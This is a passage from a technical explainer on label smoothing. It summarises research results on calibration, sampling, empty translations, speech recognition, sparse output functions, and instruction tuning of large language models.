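| Graduated smoothing | 5.07 | 27.76 | 28.07 |

Ordinary smoothing removed about a third of the calibration error, and graduated smoothing removed three-quarters. With a beam size of 10, smoothing had little effect on BLEU. With a beam size of 100, the hard-target model got worse while the smoothed models did not, so ordinary smoothing's advantage grew from 0.13 to 0.75 points. However, smoothing worsened another problem with wide beams in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), increasing the share of empty translations in all four translation directions.

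Compared with ordinary smoothing, graduated smoothing also raised the share of underconfident tokens from 14.1% to 31.6%, while reducing the share of overconfident ones from 39.7% to 29.1%. It worked best on tokens with confidence between 0.4 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues hope that calibrated confidence will help human translators find mistakes, but a lower ECE does not guarantee this, since smoothing can improve an image classifier's calibration while making its errors harder to detect.

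Enlarging the model can undo some of the improvement in calibration. When Wang and colleagues deepened both halves of the Transformer from 6 to 24 layers, BLEU rose from 27.65 to 28.86 but the ECE rose from 14.26 to 14.99. Deepening only the encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, gave a BLEU of 29.09 and left the ECE almost unchanged at 14.28.

### Why sampling goes wrong

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws random translations from the model, one token at a time, and compares each with all the others using a measure such as BLEURT. It outputs the translation that agrees best with the rest on average, rather than the most probable one. Yan and colleagues found that label smoothing severely degrades this method's results. The table gives BLEURT scores for English to German with 50 random translations per sentence.

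| α | Beam search | MBR | MBR, lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 21.0 | 69.8 |

BLEURT is used both to select the MBR translations and to score them, which biases the comparison with beam search in MBR's favor. This bias does not explain why MBR gets so much worse as α rises.

Random sampling suffers because each token in a sentence is another chance to draw a wrong one. A model that fits its smoothed targets exactly at α = 0.1 gives each correct token a probability of 90%, so the probability of drawing 30 correct tokens in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The other 96% of random translations contain at least one token drawn from the whole vocabulary, and the model then has to continue from that mistake. At α = 0.2, only about 0.1% of translations would contain no such token. Beam search is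 much less affected because it doesn't draw tokens at random, and smoothing hardly changes which tokens rank highest.

Yan and colleagues repair the damage by dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 before sampling. They prove that for a model that fits its targets exactly, this is equivalent to training with a smaller α. With 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, for example, such a model's correct logit exceeds each of the others by 12.6. A temperature of 0.5 doubles this gap to 25.1, which reduces the total probability of the wrong tokens from 10% to less than one in a million.

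Although real models do not fit their targets exactly, tuning the sampling temperature recovered almost all of the lost quality without retraining. It also improved the hard-target model by 1.4 points, so ordinary training leaves more randomness than MBR decoding needs. Developers who sample from a smoothed model should therefore tune the temperature first.

### Spreading the probability in speech recognition

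An attention-based speech recogniser works much like a translation model. An encoder processes the recording, and a decoder produces the transcript one character or token at a time, using attention to select the relevant part of the sound. Label smoothing can therefore be applied to each character or token, as in translation.

*Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (Chorowski and Jaitly, 2016) compared two kinds of label smoothing on recordings of people reading from the Wall Street Journal. Unigram smoothing, with α = 0.05, spreads probability across characters according to how often each occurs. Neighbourhood smoothing, a new method, gives the share α to the characters just before and after the correct one in the transcript.

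With α = 0.1, the correct character has a target of 0.9, its immediate neighbours have 0.036 each, and the characters two places away have 0.014 each. For the "a" in "planet", the immediate neighbours are "l" and "n", and the characters two places away are "p" and "e". This is meant to make the recogniser more likely to skip a character than to make some other mistake, because it can recover more easily from a skip. The table gives word error rates in per cent, averaged over two runs.

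| Training | Recogniser alone | With a separate language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Unigram smoothing | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Both kinds of smoothing removed between a fifth and a quarter of the errors. Two runs per method are too few to show which works better, especially since each was slightly better in one column. Pereyra and colleagues found a similar reduction on the same recordings, from 14.2% to 11.3% with uniform smoothing and to 11.0% with unigram smoothing. The difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs. But unigram smoothing was less sensitive to the choice of α and did not need special treatment for tokens that never occur as labels, such as the marker for the start of a transcript.

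On the much smaller TIMIT data set, Pereyra and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced the error rate for individual speech sounds from 23.2% to 21.6%, even though the model already used dropout.

Chorowski and Jaitly also examined why smoothing helps. A recogniser trained on hard targets is so confident that beam search rarely explores alternatives, such as a word that sounds the same but is spelled differently. Raising the temperature of the recogniser's outputs let beam search find better transcripts, but the search also had to be prevented from ending them too soon. For recognisers trained with smoothing, adjusting the temperature brought no further benefit.

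Smoothing also reduced the error rate by nearly 3 percentage points with greedy decoding, whose output does not depend on temperature. So the smoothed recogniser made better predictions and was also easier to search. This agrees with Müller and colleagues' result for translation. One reason, Chorowski and Jaitly suggest, is that once a hard-target model is nearly certain of a character, its encoder learns little more from that example.

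The gain was smaller in a recogniser with far more training data. In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) trained one on 12,500 hours of Google voice searches. Uniform smoothing reduced its word error rate from 7.1% to 6.7%, a relative reduction of about 6%. They had already added several other improvements, which may have left fewer errors for smoothing to correct.

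### Recognisers without a target for each moment

Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, is a different way to train a recogniser, in which the network predicts a character or a blank for every short slice of the recording. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the transcript, so "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". Many sequences can produce the correct transcript, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability.

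No single character is the correct label for a given slice, so there is no target to smooth. Kim, Seltzer and colleagues (2017), in *Improved training for online end-to-end speech recognition systems*, instead added a penalty for confident predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × CTC loss + α Σ_t KL(p_t‖u)

where p_t is the prediction for slice t and u is the uniform distribution. They call this label smoothing, but the order of the arguments makes it the confidence penalty described earlier. With α = 0.05 and 3,400 hours of speech, it reduced the word error rate of a recogniser that works while the user is speaking from 41.0% to 35.4%. For one that hears the whole recording first, the rate fell from 27.8% to 25.5%.

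The larger gain is partly due to a weak baseline. The first recogniser was hard to train from random weights, and starting from a network trained with an older, more laborious method reduced its error rate to 30.8% without any smoothing.

More recent methods fit the penalty to CTC more closely. *AdaMER-CTC* (2024) adds an adaptive term that encourages predictions with higher entropy. A variant in *CR-CTC* (2024) pulls each slice's prediction towards a weighted average of itself (weight 0.5) and the predictions for the slices on either side (0.25 each). This discourages abrupt spikes in probability without making every character equally likely.

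### Recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Label smoothing is still common in speech-to-text models. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) lists the uniform, unigram and neighbourhood versions as remedies for overconfidence. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a label-smoothed loss to fine-tune Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. For Transformers in general, the tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives 0.1 as the typical value of α.

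Many large recognisers also still use the kind of decoder that works well with smoothing. *OWLS* (2025), a family of multilingual models, combines an attention-based loss with a CTC loss weighted at 0.3. Canary-1B-v2 (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) has a Transformer decoder and was trained on 1.7 million hours of data in 25 languages, more than a hundred times as much data as Chiu and colleagues used. The gains from smoothing tend to shrink as data grow, so the 6% reduction in errors that Chiu and colleagues found may overstate what smoothing adds to a recogniser trained on this much data.

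## Why does it harm models whose outputs should be sparse?

At most points in a sentence, only a few words can come next, so a good model should give nearly all the others a probability of zero. Label smoothing gives each of them a positive target and takes that probability from the correct word. This reduction compounds with each word, which makes long translations look less probable than short or even empty ones. The effect lowers BLEU by at most a few tenths of a point with the small beams that translation systems normally use, but can lower it by about a point with very wide beams.

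### Words that cannot come next

A sentence that begins "The cat sat on the" can continue with "mat" or "sofa" but not with "of" or "were". According to *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025), only a few words are likely to follow a fixed prefix. A sparse output distribution gives all the other words a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a single word with zero probability gives the whole sentence zero probability.

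*Generalized Entropy Regularization* proves that smoothing forbids such an output. The smoothed loss contains a term for every class k:

−(α/K) ln p_k

As p_k approaches zero, this term grows without limit. No other term can offset it, because −ln p is never negative. The loss is therefore infinite if any token in the vocabulary has zero probability. The confidence penalty remains finite at zero probability, so it allows sparse outputs.

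Softmax never produces an exact zero, so an ordinary model can only approach sparsity by making some probabilities very small. Label smoothing barely penalizes a few near-zero probabilities, but the penalty grows with their number. With α = 0.1 and 32,000 tokens, lowering one wrong token from its target of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁰ adds only 0.0001 nats to the loss. Doing the same to every wrong token adds more than 3 nats.

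### Alternatives with the same entropy

The same paper places label smoothing and the confidence penalty at opposite ends of a family of entropy regularizers. For a prediction p, the uniform distribution u and a number g between 0 and 1, the penalty is

[H((1 − g)u + g p) − (1 − g)H(u) − g H(p)] / [g(1 − g)]

This penalty compares the entropy of a blend of u and p with the average of their separate entropies. It becomes the confidence penalty as g approaches 0 and the label-smoothing divergence as g approaches 1. Zero probabilities in p make it infinite only in the label-smoothing limit.

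In news summarisation, three members of the family did about equally well at almost the same entropy. Smoothing and the confidence penalty both scored 40.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures a summary's overlap with a human one, and g = 0.5 scored 40.8. Their average entropy was 19% or 20% of the maximum. Without regularization, the model scored 40.5 with an average entropy of 8%.

The pattern was weaker in translation. When the strength of each penalty was tuned, the confidence penalty came within 0.3 BLEU of smoothing on three datasets, but the best models had different entropies (81% against 40% of the maximum in one case). Entropy predicted BLEU better than g did, although in a statistical test g still made a difference at a given entropy. Smoothing was harder to tune because a narrower range of strengths gave results close to the best.

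Among translation models matched for entropy, the confidence penalty gave 54% of words a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), compared with 38% for smoothing. Below e⁻¹⁵ (about 0.0000003), the shares were 0.7% and 0.0%. The difference is in the direction expected from the proof, but allowing zeros does not make a softmax model produce many of them. The paper still recommends the confidence penalty and related methods over smoothing for generating language.

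### How an empty translation wins

A translation model ends every sentence with an end-of-sentence token. If this token comes first, the translation is empty. Training data normally contain no empty translations, but with α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, label smoothing still gives the end-of-sentence token a target probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ at the first step.

The probability of an empty translation has only one factor, whereas an output of 30 predictions has 30. The longer output becomes less probable than the empty one once the geometric mean of its token probabilities falls below

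(3.1 × 10⁻⁶)^(1/30) ≈ 0.66

A model can fall below this level without making any mistakes. Suppose two words are equally good at 14 of the 30 positions, and only one word is correct at each of the other 16. A model that fits its smoothed targets gives each of the two equally good words a probability of about 0.45, and each single correct word 0.90. The geometric mean over the 30 positions is then 0.65.

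*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* measured the effect with a beam size of 512 on 200 sentences per direction. The table gives the percentage of translations that were empty. In the last column, the model used a different end token for each sentence length.

| Direction | Hard targets | Smoothed, α = 0.1 | Smoothed, separate end tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 43.0 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
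| English to German | 42.5 | 52.5 | 2.0 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Smoothing added about ten percentage points between German and English. It added only one or two sentences out of 200 between Chinese and Japanese, which could be chance.

The paper gives a typical 20-word German-to-English example. With hard targets, the log-probability of the human translation is about −0.40 per word, or −8.0 in total, which is higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the human translation's log-probability falls to −0.51 per word, or −10.2 in total, which is lower than the empty translation's −9.41.

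In this example, smoothing made the empty translation slightly less probable, and it ranked above the full translation only because the full translation's probability fell more. The empty translation's probability was still about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 26 times the target for the end token. So the positive target explains little of the harm in these models, and most of it comes from the lower probability of the correct words.

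The rest of the problem comes from using one end token for all lengths. The network has to learn a single set of output weights that makes this token likely at many positions, which also raises its probability at the first position. Separate end tokens almost eliminated empty translations, but the experiment also exempted these tokens from smoothing, which may account for part of the improvement. There is clearer evidence from English-to-German models trained without smoothing, where limiting the training data to the most common half of the target lengths for each source length reduced the share of empty translations from 42.5% to 1.0%.

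### A penalty on every token

Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, derive the bias towards short translations directly. If q is the true probability of a token, a model that fits its smoothed targets predicts (1 − α)q + α/K. For any plausible token the second part is negligible, so the log-probability of a translation with T tokens is approximately

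Σ ln q + T ln(1 − α)

At α = 0.1, smoothing lowers a translation's log-probability by 0.105 nats per token. This makes a 30-token translation about 8 times less probable relative to a 10-token one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a translation of 121 tokens or more is always less probable than an empty one, even if the model is as certain of every token as smoothing allows.

Liang and colleagues reverse the bias after training:

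1. Subtract a small amount from the probability of every token.
2. Set any negative results to zero.
3. Rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.

For a model that fits its targets exactly, subtracting α/K recovers the true probabilities. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English with α = 0.1 and no adjustment for length. The corrected scores come from subtracting 1/K for a beam size of 4 and 100/K for a beam size of 200.

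| Target language | Beam 4, hard | Beam 4, smoothed | Beam 4, corrected | Beam 200, hard | Beam 200, smoothed | Beam 200, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 24.1 |
| German | 40.3 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| French | 38.9 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 28.6 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 26.5 |

With the wide beam, subtracting the theoretically correct α/K (0.1/K here) gained 0.2 to 0.9 BLEU, and subtracting more usually gained more. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method also removes noise from other sources. Subtracting 100/K eliminates every token with a probability below 0.3%, which makes the output sparse. They did not try the subtraction on the hard-target models, which might have improved too.

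The per-token penalty also distorts confidence in whole sentences. For English to German, the human translation was among the smoothed model's 200 best candidates 13.6% of the time, but the model assigned all 200 a total probability of only 3.1%. The model trained on hard targets assigned its candidates 9.7%. So a model can be well calibrated on tokens, as Müller and colleagues found, and still be badly underconfident about sentences.

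### The harm at ordinary beam sizes

Beam search usually misses the empty translation, even when the model gives it the highest probability. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than a finished one. The most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, and exact search scored 2.1 BLEU. Beam search with a beam size of 10 produced no empty translations and scored 30.3 BLEU.

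A narrow beam can prevent empty translations. With a beam of ten, the empty translation stays in the beam only if the end token is among the ten most likely first tokens. A beam of several hundred is more likely to keep it, and it can then beat the longer candidates, whose probabilities shrink with each added token.

At a beam size of 4, Liang and colleagues' smoothed models scored between 0.3 BLEU below and 0.9 above the hard-target models, and correcting the length bias added at most 0.3 (for German, by subtracting 10/K). Smoothing's benefits therefore usually outweigh its length bias at this beam size. Many systems also divide a translation's log-probability by its length. When Stahlberg and Byrne did this on the 48% of sentences they could search exactly, BLEU under exact search rose from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a beam size of 10.

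Small beams are still the norm. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes beam search as the most widely used method and lists a bias towards short translations and worse results with wide beams among its limitations.

Training against early endings has a similarly limited benefit. In *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021) examined models trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1. At 34% to 56% of positions in human translations, the models gave a higher probability to stopping there than to completing the sentence. Further training without smoothing and with a penalty on such cases cut the rate to as little as 3% for one model. BLEU improved only with large beams.

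Wide beams also harm models that never used smoothing. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained translation models on hard targets and found that BLEU peaked at a beam size of 4 and then fell sharply. For grammar correction, the same kind of network did not get worse with wide beams. Stahlberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of acceptable answers, since a sentence has many good translations but few good corrections.

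*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows why the number of good outputs matters even for a perfectly trained model. Suppose noise in the training data replaces some correct outputs with one of ten bad ones. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable only when noise affects more than a third of the examples. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, a noise rate of 10⁻²⁹ is enough.

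Label smoothing is equivalent, on average, to random relabelling, so it adds this kind of noise. The first word would be relabelled as the end token about three times in a million. But other sources of noise can have the same effect. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts they gave LLaMA-7B, a general language model.

### Outputs with real zeros

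Entmax is a family of functions that replace softmax and can give exact zeros. A common version, 1.5-entmax, computes

p_k = max(0, z_k/2 − t)²

where t is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whereas 1.5-entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) describes the family as running from softmax to sparsemax, which gives 1, 0 and 0 in this example.

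Cross-entropy cannot train a model with sparse outputs because its logarithm is undefined at zero. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (2026) notes this when applying entmax to recommendations. Researchers instead use a Fenchel–Young loss, which is designed to match the output function. Its slope is p_k − q_k, the same as for cross-entropy with softmax.

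*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (Peters and Martins, 2021) uses the smoothed target in this loss. It proves that, apart from a constant, this adds α(z_correct − mean z) to the hard-target loss, the same term that smoothing adds to cross-entropy. The term depends on logits, not log-probabilities, so it stays finite when some probabilities are zero.

Label smoothing works against sparsity because the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the smoothed target, which has no zeros. Trained models don't reach that minimum, but their outputs do become less sparse. Peters and Martins' translation models gave positive probability to about 0.1% of the vocabulary on average when trained with hard targets, and to between 0.8% and 8.7% when trained with smoothing at α = 0.1.

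The table shows the percentage of held-out sentences for which a model gave the empty translation a higher probability than the output of beam search with a beam size of 5. Each percentage is an average over three runs.

| Direction | Softmax, hard | Softmax, α = 0.1 | Entmax, hard | Entmax, α = 0.01 | Entmax, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 8.1 | 22.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
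| English to German | 13.0 | 30.3 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Japanese to English | 23.1 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 15.7 |
| English to Japanese | 14.4 | 31.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.9 |
| Romanian to English | 9.1 | 54.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 35.1 |
| English to Romanian | 4.3 | 47.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 44.1 |

Entmax with hard targets almost removed the problem. Strong smoothing brought it back in four of the six directions, though results in three of those four varied widely between runs. Entmax with hard targets also had a higher BLEU than smoothed softmax in five directions, and adding smoothing to entmax changed BLEU by at most 0.3 in either direction.

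Smoothing is more useful in tasks with short, nearly deterministic answers, even though their ideal outputs are the sparsest. One example is word inflection, such as producing the German plural "Brüder" from "Bruder". *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) found that the empty string was never a Transformer's most probable answer across 90 languages. Accuracy was 90.3% with greedy decoding and 90.4% with a beam size of 100. A penalty can build up over only a few characters in a word, and the correct word has no equally good alternatives to share its probability.

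Peters and Martins tested models on inflecting words and converting spelling to pronunciation, both with little training data. The table shows the percentage of words pronounced incorrectly and the percentage inflected correctly, with α tuned for each task.

| Output function | Wrong pronunciation, hard | Wrong pronunciation, smoothed | Correct inflection, hard | Correct inflection, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
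| Softmax | 18.14 | 15.55 | 50.16 | 52.72 |
| 1.5-entmax | 15.25 | 14.18 | 55.21 | 57.40 |
| Sparsemax | 15.08 | 14.17 | 56.01 | 57.77 |

Smoothing improved results with all three output functions on both tasks. Switching from softmax to either sparse function helped more than smoothing softmax did, and combining the two changes gave the best results. For pronunciation, the sparse models worked best with much less smoothing than softmax (an α of 0.04, compared with 0.15).

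## Does it keep large language models calibrated?

Label smoothing usually keeps language models much better calibrated during instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow requests, with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It does not cover the confidence percentages that chatbots give when asked, or the reinforcement learning that often follows instruction tuning.

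### Three kinds of confidence

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on requests paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the response. The model predicts each token from the whole vocabulary, so developers can smooth the token's target as they would in translation.

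A language model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to the next token, which smoothing acts on. On a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take only the probabilities of the answer options and rescale them to sum to 1. They can also prompt the model to output its confidence as a percentage. The smoothing experiments below measure confidence in multiple-choice answers.

Rescaling the probabilities over the answer options removes most of the underconfidence that smoothing would otherwise cause. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, A is correct 80% of the time and B 20%. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an ideal smoothed model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B 0.18, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the vocabulary. After rescaling, A's share is 0.72/0.90, or 80%, so the model is calibrated on the question even though it is underconfident about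 the next token.

### How instruction tuning affects calibration

Base models are usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the versions released as chatbots are not. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs of models on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The "tuned" columns are for instruction-tuned models prompted in their usual chat format.

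| Model | Accuracy (%), base | Accuracy (%), tuned | ECE of options, base | ECE of options, tuned | ECE of stated percentage, base | ECE of stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
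| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

Tuning made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, it raised the ECE of the option probabilities by 13 percentage points, and the chat format added almost 3 more. The percentages the models stated look especially poorly calibrated partly because the researchers asked about all four options separately. A model that says it is 90% sure of each one has an ECE of 0.65, since only a quarter of the options are correct. The models' stated confidence was also 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared as their own response than when the same answer came from the user.

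Released chat models have often also had preference training or reinforcement learning, so these figures do not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) offers a closer comparison between the base model Pythia and Dolly, which starts from the same weights and adds instruction tuning. On questions about causal language, Pythia had an ECE of 0.13 and Dolly had 0.36.

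But fine-tuning can improve calibration if the training data match the test data. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with hard targets on the same seven tasks they later tested it on, and its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Cross-entropy should have this effect when the training data are representative. Overconfidence is more likely when a model is trained on general requests and then is tested on a different kind of question.

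### Smoothing during instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tested that situation in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They compared hard targets with smoothing at α = 0.1 by tuning three base models on each of three instruction datasets (Alpaca, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes). They evaluated the models on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). Each cell gives the result with hard targets, then with smoothing.

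| Tuning data | Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU ECE | HellaSwag ECE | ARC-Easy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9 / 59.0 | 0.134 / 0.094 | 0.127 / 0.087 | 0.099 / 0.071 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8 / 63.6 | 0.113 / 0.073 | 0.162 / 0.087 | 0.070 / 0.037 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8 / 53.2 | 0.343 / 0.125 | 0.127 / 0.087 | 0.131 / 0.069 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0 / 60.3 | 0.096 / 0.028 | 0.044 / 0.021 | 0.078 / 0.030 |
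| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1 / 64.6 | 0.050 / 0.012 | 0.049 / 0.025 | 0.058 / 0.035 |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3 / 53.1 | 0.341 / 0.020 | 0.082 / 0.041 | 0.086 / 0.029 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2 / 60.2 | 0.071 / 0.014 | 0.041 / 0.021 | 0.066 / 0.036 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4 / 64.6 | 0.038 / 0.016 | 0.063 / 0.038 | 0.065 / 0.041 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1 / 54.2 | 0.353 / 0.016 | 0.125 / 0.077 | 0.131 / 0.038 |

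Smoothing lowered the ECE in all 27 comparisons, often by more than half. Across the three tests, the average change in accuracy was close to zero, with a largest fall of 1.0 percentage point and a largest gain of 1.1. The HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca tuning are identical, including the accuracies, so one of them is probably a copying error.

The effect of smoothing may be less predictable on other tasks. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-3B to use software tools, with α between 0.03 and 0.20. Smoothing improved accuracy by at most about three points, and some values of α did worse than hard targets.

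The table compares smoothing only with models that had no correction after training. Temperature scaling might have closed much of the gap, as it did for image classifiers. ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and smoothing often makes that separation worse in image classification.

Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning harms calibration by making a model's features less diverse. They rely on an earlier theorem in which the upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data rises as features become more dependent on one another. They argue that smoothing preserves diversity because it is equivalent to a form of statistical estimation that has separated examples better in other settings. This argument is indirect, because a higher upper limit does not necessarily mean a higher error. Also, in image classifiers, smoothing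 makes the features within a class more alike.

### Hidden size and vocabulary size

Huang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 models of three sizes on the same data. Smoothing clearly helped the model with 8 billion parameters, but it helped the ones with 3 billion and 1 billion much less. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very confident, so it has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove.

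The logits are products of the output weights and the D features of the last hidden layer, where D is the hidden size. If neither the weights nor the features exceed a certain size, the largest possible gap between one logit and all the others is approximately

largest gap = ρ√D

where ρ combines the two size limits. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the highest possible next-token confidence is then

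1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−gap))

For example, if the largest possible gap is 12, confidence can reach 84% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 39% with 256,000. Quadrupling the hidden size doubles the largest gap to 24, so confidence can exceed 99.99% with either vocabulary.

One comparison fits this account: smoothing changed Gemma 2B less than Llama 3.2 1B, which has the same hidden size (2,048) but a smaller vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B fits less easily. Its hidden size is only 2,304 and its vocabulary is 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model on MMLU with hard targets and gained the most from smoothing.

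Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, which keeps Gemma 2's logits within a fixed range. They say it lets small models become overconfident. But a cap shrinks large logits, which by the formula above should lower the highest possible confidence.

The theorem also limits confidence in the next token, whereas the tests measure confidence in an answer option. With 256,000 tokens, a logit gap of 12 allows a next-token confidence of at most 39%, but rescaling the probabilities of four answer options to add up to 1 can give the leading option 99.998%. A model could therefore be unable to reach high next-token confidence and still be badly overconfident on MMLU. The cause of the weaker effect in small Llama models remains uncertain.

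### The memory cost

Computing the loss also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, the table of logits has 2.1 billion entries and takes about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Standard software stores several such tables.

The hard-target loss needs only the correct token's logit and the logarithm of the sum in the softmax. Efficient programs calculate the logits in small blocks and discard each block after use. Smoothing also needs the average of all the logits, which many of these programs do not calculate. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program that adds up each block's logits while they are still in the GPU's fast memory, so it never stores the full table of logits.

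The figures below are for the loss and its gradients for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. PyTorch is a machine-learning library, and Liger Kernels is a set of memory-saving programs for training language models.

| Method | Memory, hard targets (MB) | Memory, smoothed (MB) | Time, smoothed (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 | 28,000 | 105 |
| Compiled PyTorch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 62 |
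| Liger Kernels | 5,349 | 5,349 | 155 |
| Huang and colleagues' program | 1,164 | 1,164 | 73 |

The new program uses 7% of the memory of compiled PyTorch and takes about 11 milliseconds longer. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, its training curves were indistinguishable from those of standard PyTorch. Memory is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid smoothing.

### Languages missing from the tuning data

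Instruction datasets are mostly in English and a few other widely used languages, but people use the resulting models in many more. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning also changes confidence in those other languages. They used the same three datasets and tested the models on translated questions in 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) and 29 languages (MMLU-ProX, with up to ten options per question).

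The table gives the average ECE on GlobalMMLU. After the base model, each cell shows the result with hard targets, then with α = 0.1.

| Model | Base | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.242 / 0.170 | 0.185 / 0.043 | 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.192 / 0.159 | 0.066 / 0.046 | 0.053 / 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.162 / 0.131 | 0.073 / 0.038 | 0.071 / 0.032 |

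Tuning with hard targets worsened calibration in every case. With Tulu 3 and OpenHermes, smoothing brought the ECE back near the base model's, without any training data in the affected languages. With Alpaca, most of the added calibration error remained. Smoothing lowered average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The models have little ability in Yoruba, which does not occur in the tuning data. Tuning Gemma on OpenHermes without smoothing raised its accuracy in Yoruba only from 27.6% to 29.6%, where guessing would give 25%, but raised its ECE from 0.068 to 0.240. With smoothing, accuracy was 29.0% and the ECE was 0.065, so the model's confidence stayed close to its low accuracy.

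Smoothing did not help in every language. For Mistral tuned on Alpaca, the ECE in Amharic rose from 0.144 with hard targets to 0.204 with α = 0.1 and 0.321 with α = 0.2. Smoothing with α = 0.2 also reduced the model's accuracy in English from 54.4% to 46.9%, although α = 0.1 did not reduce it.

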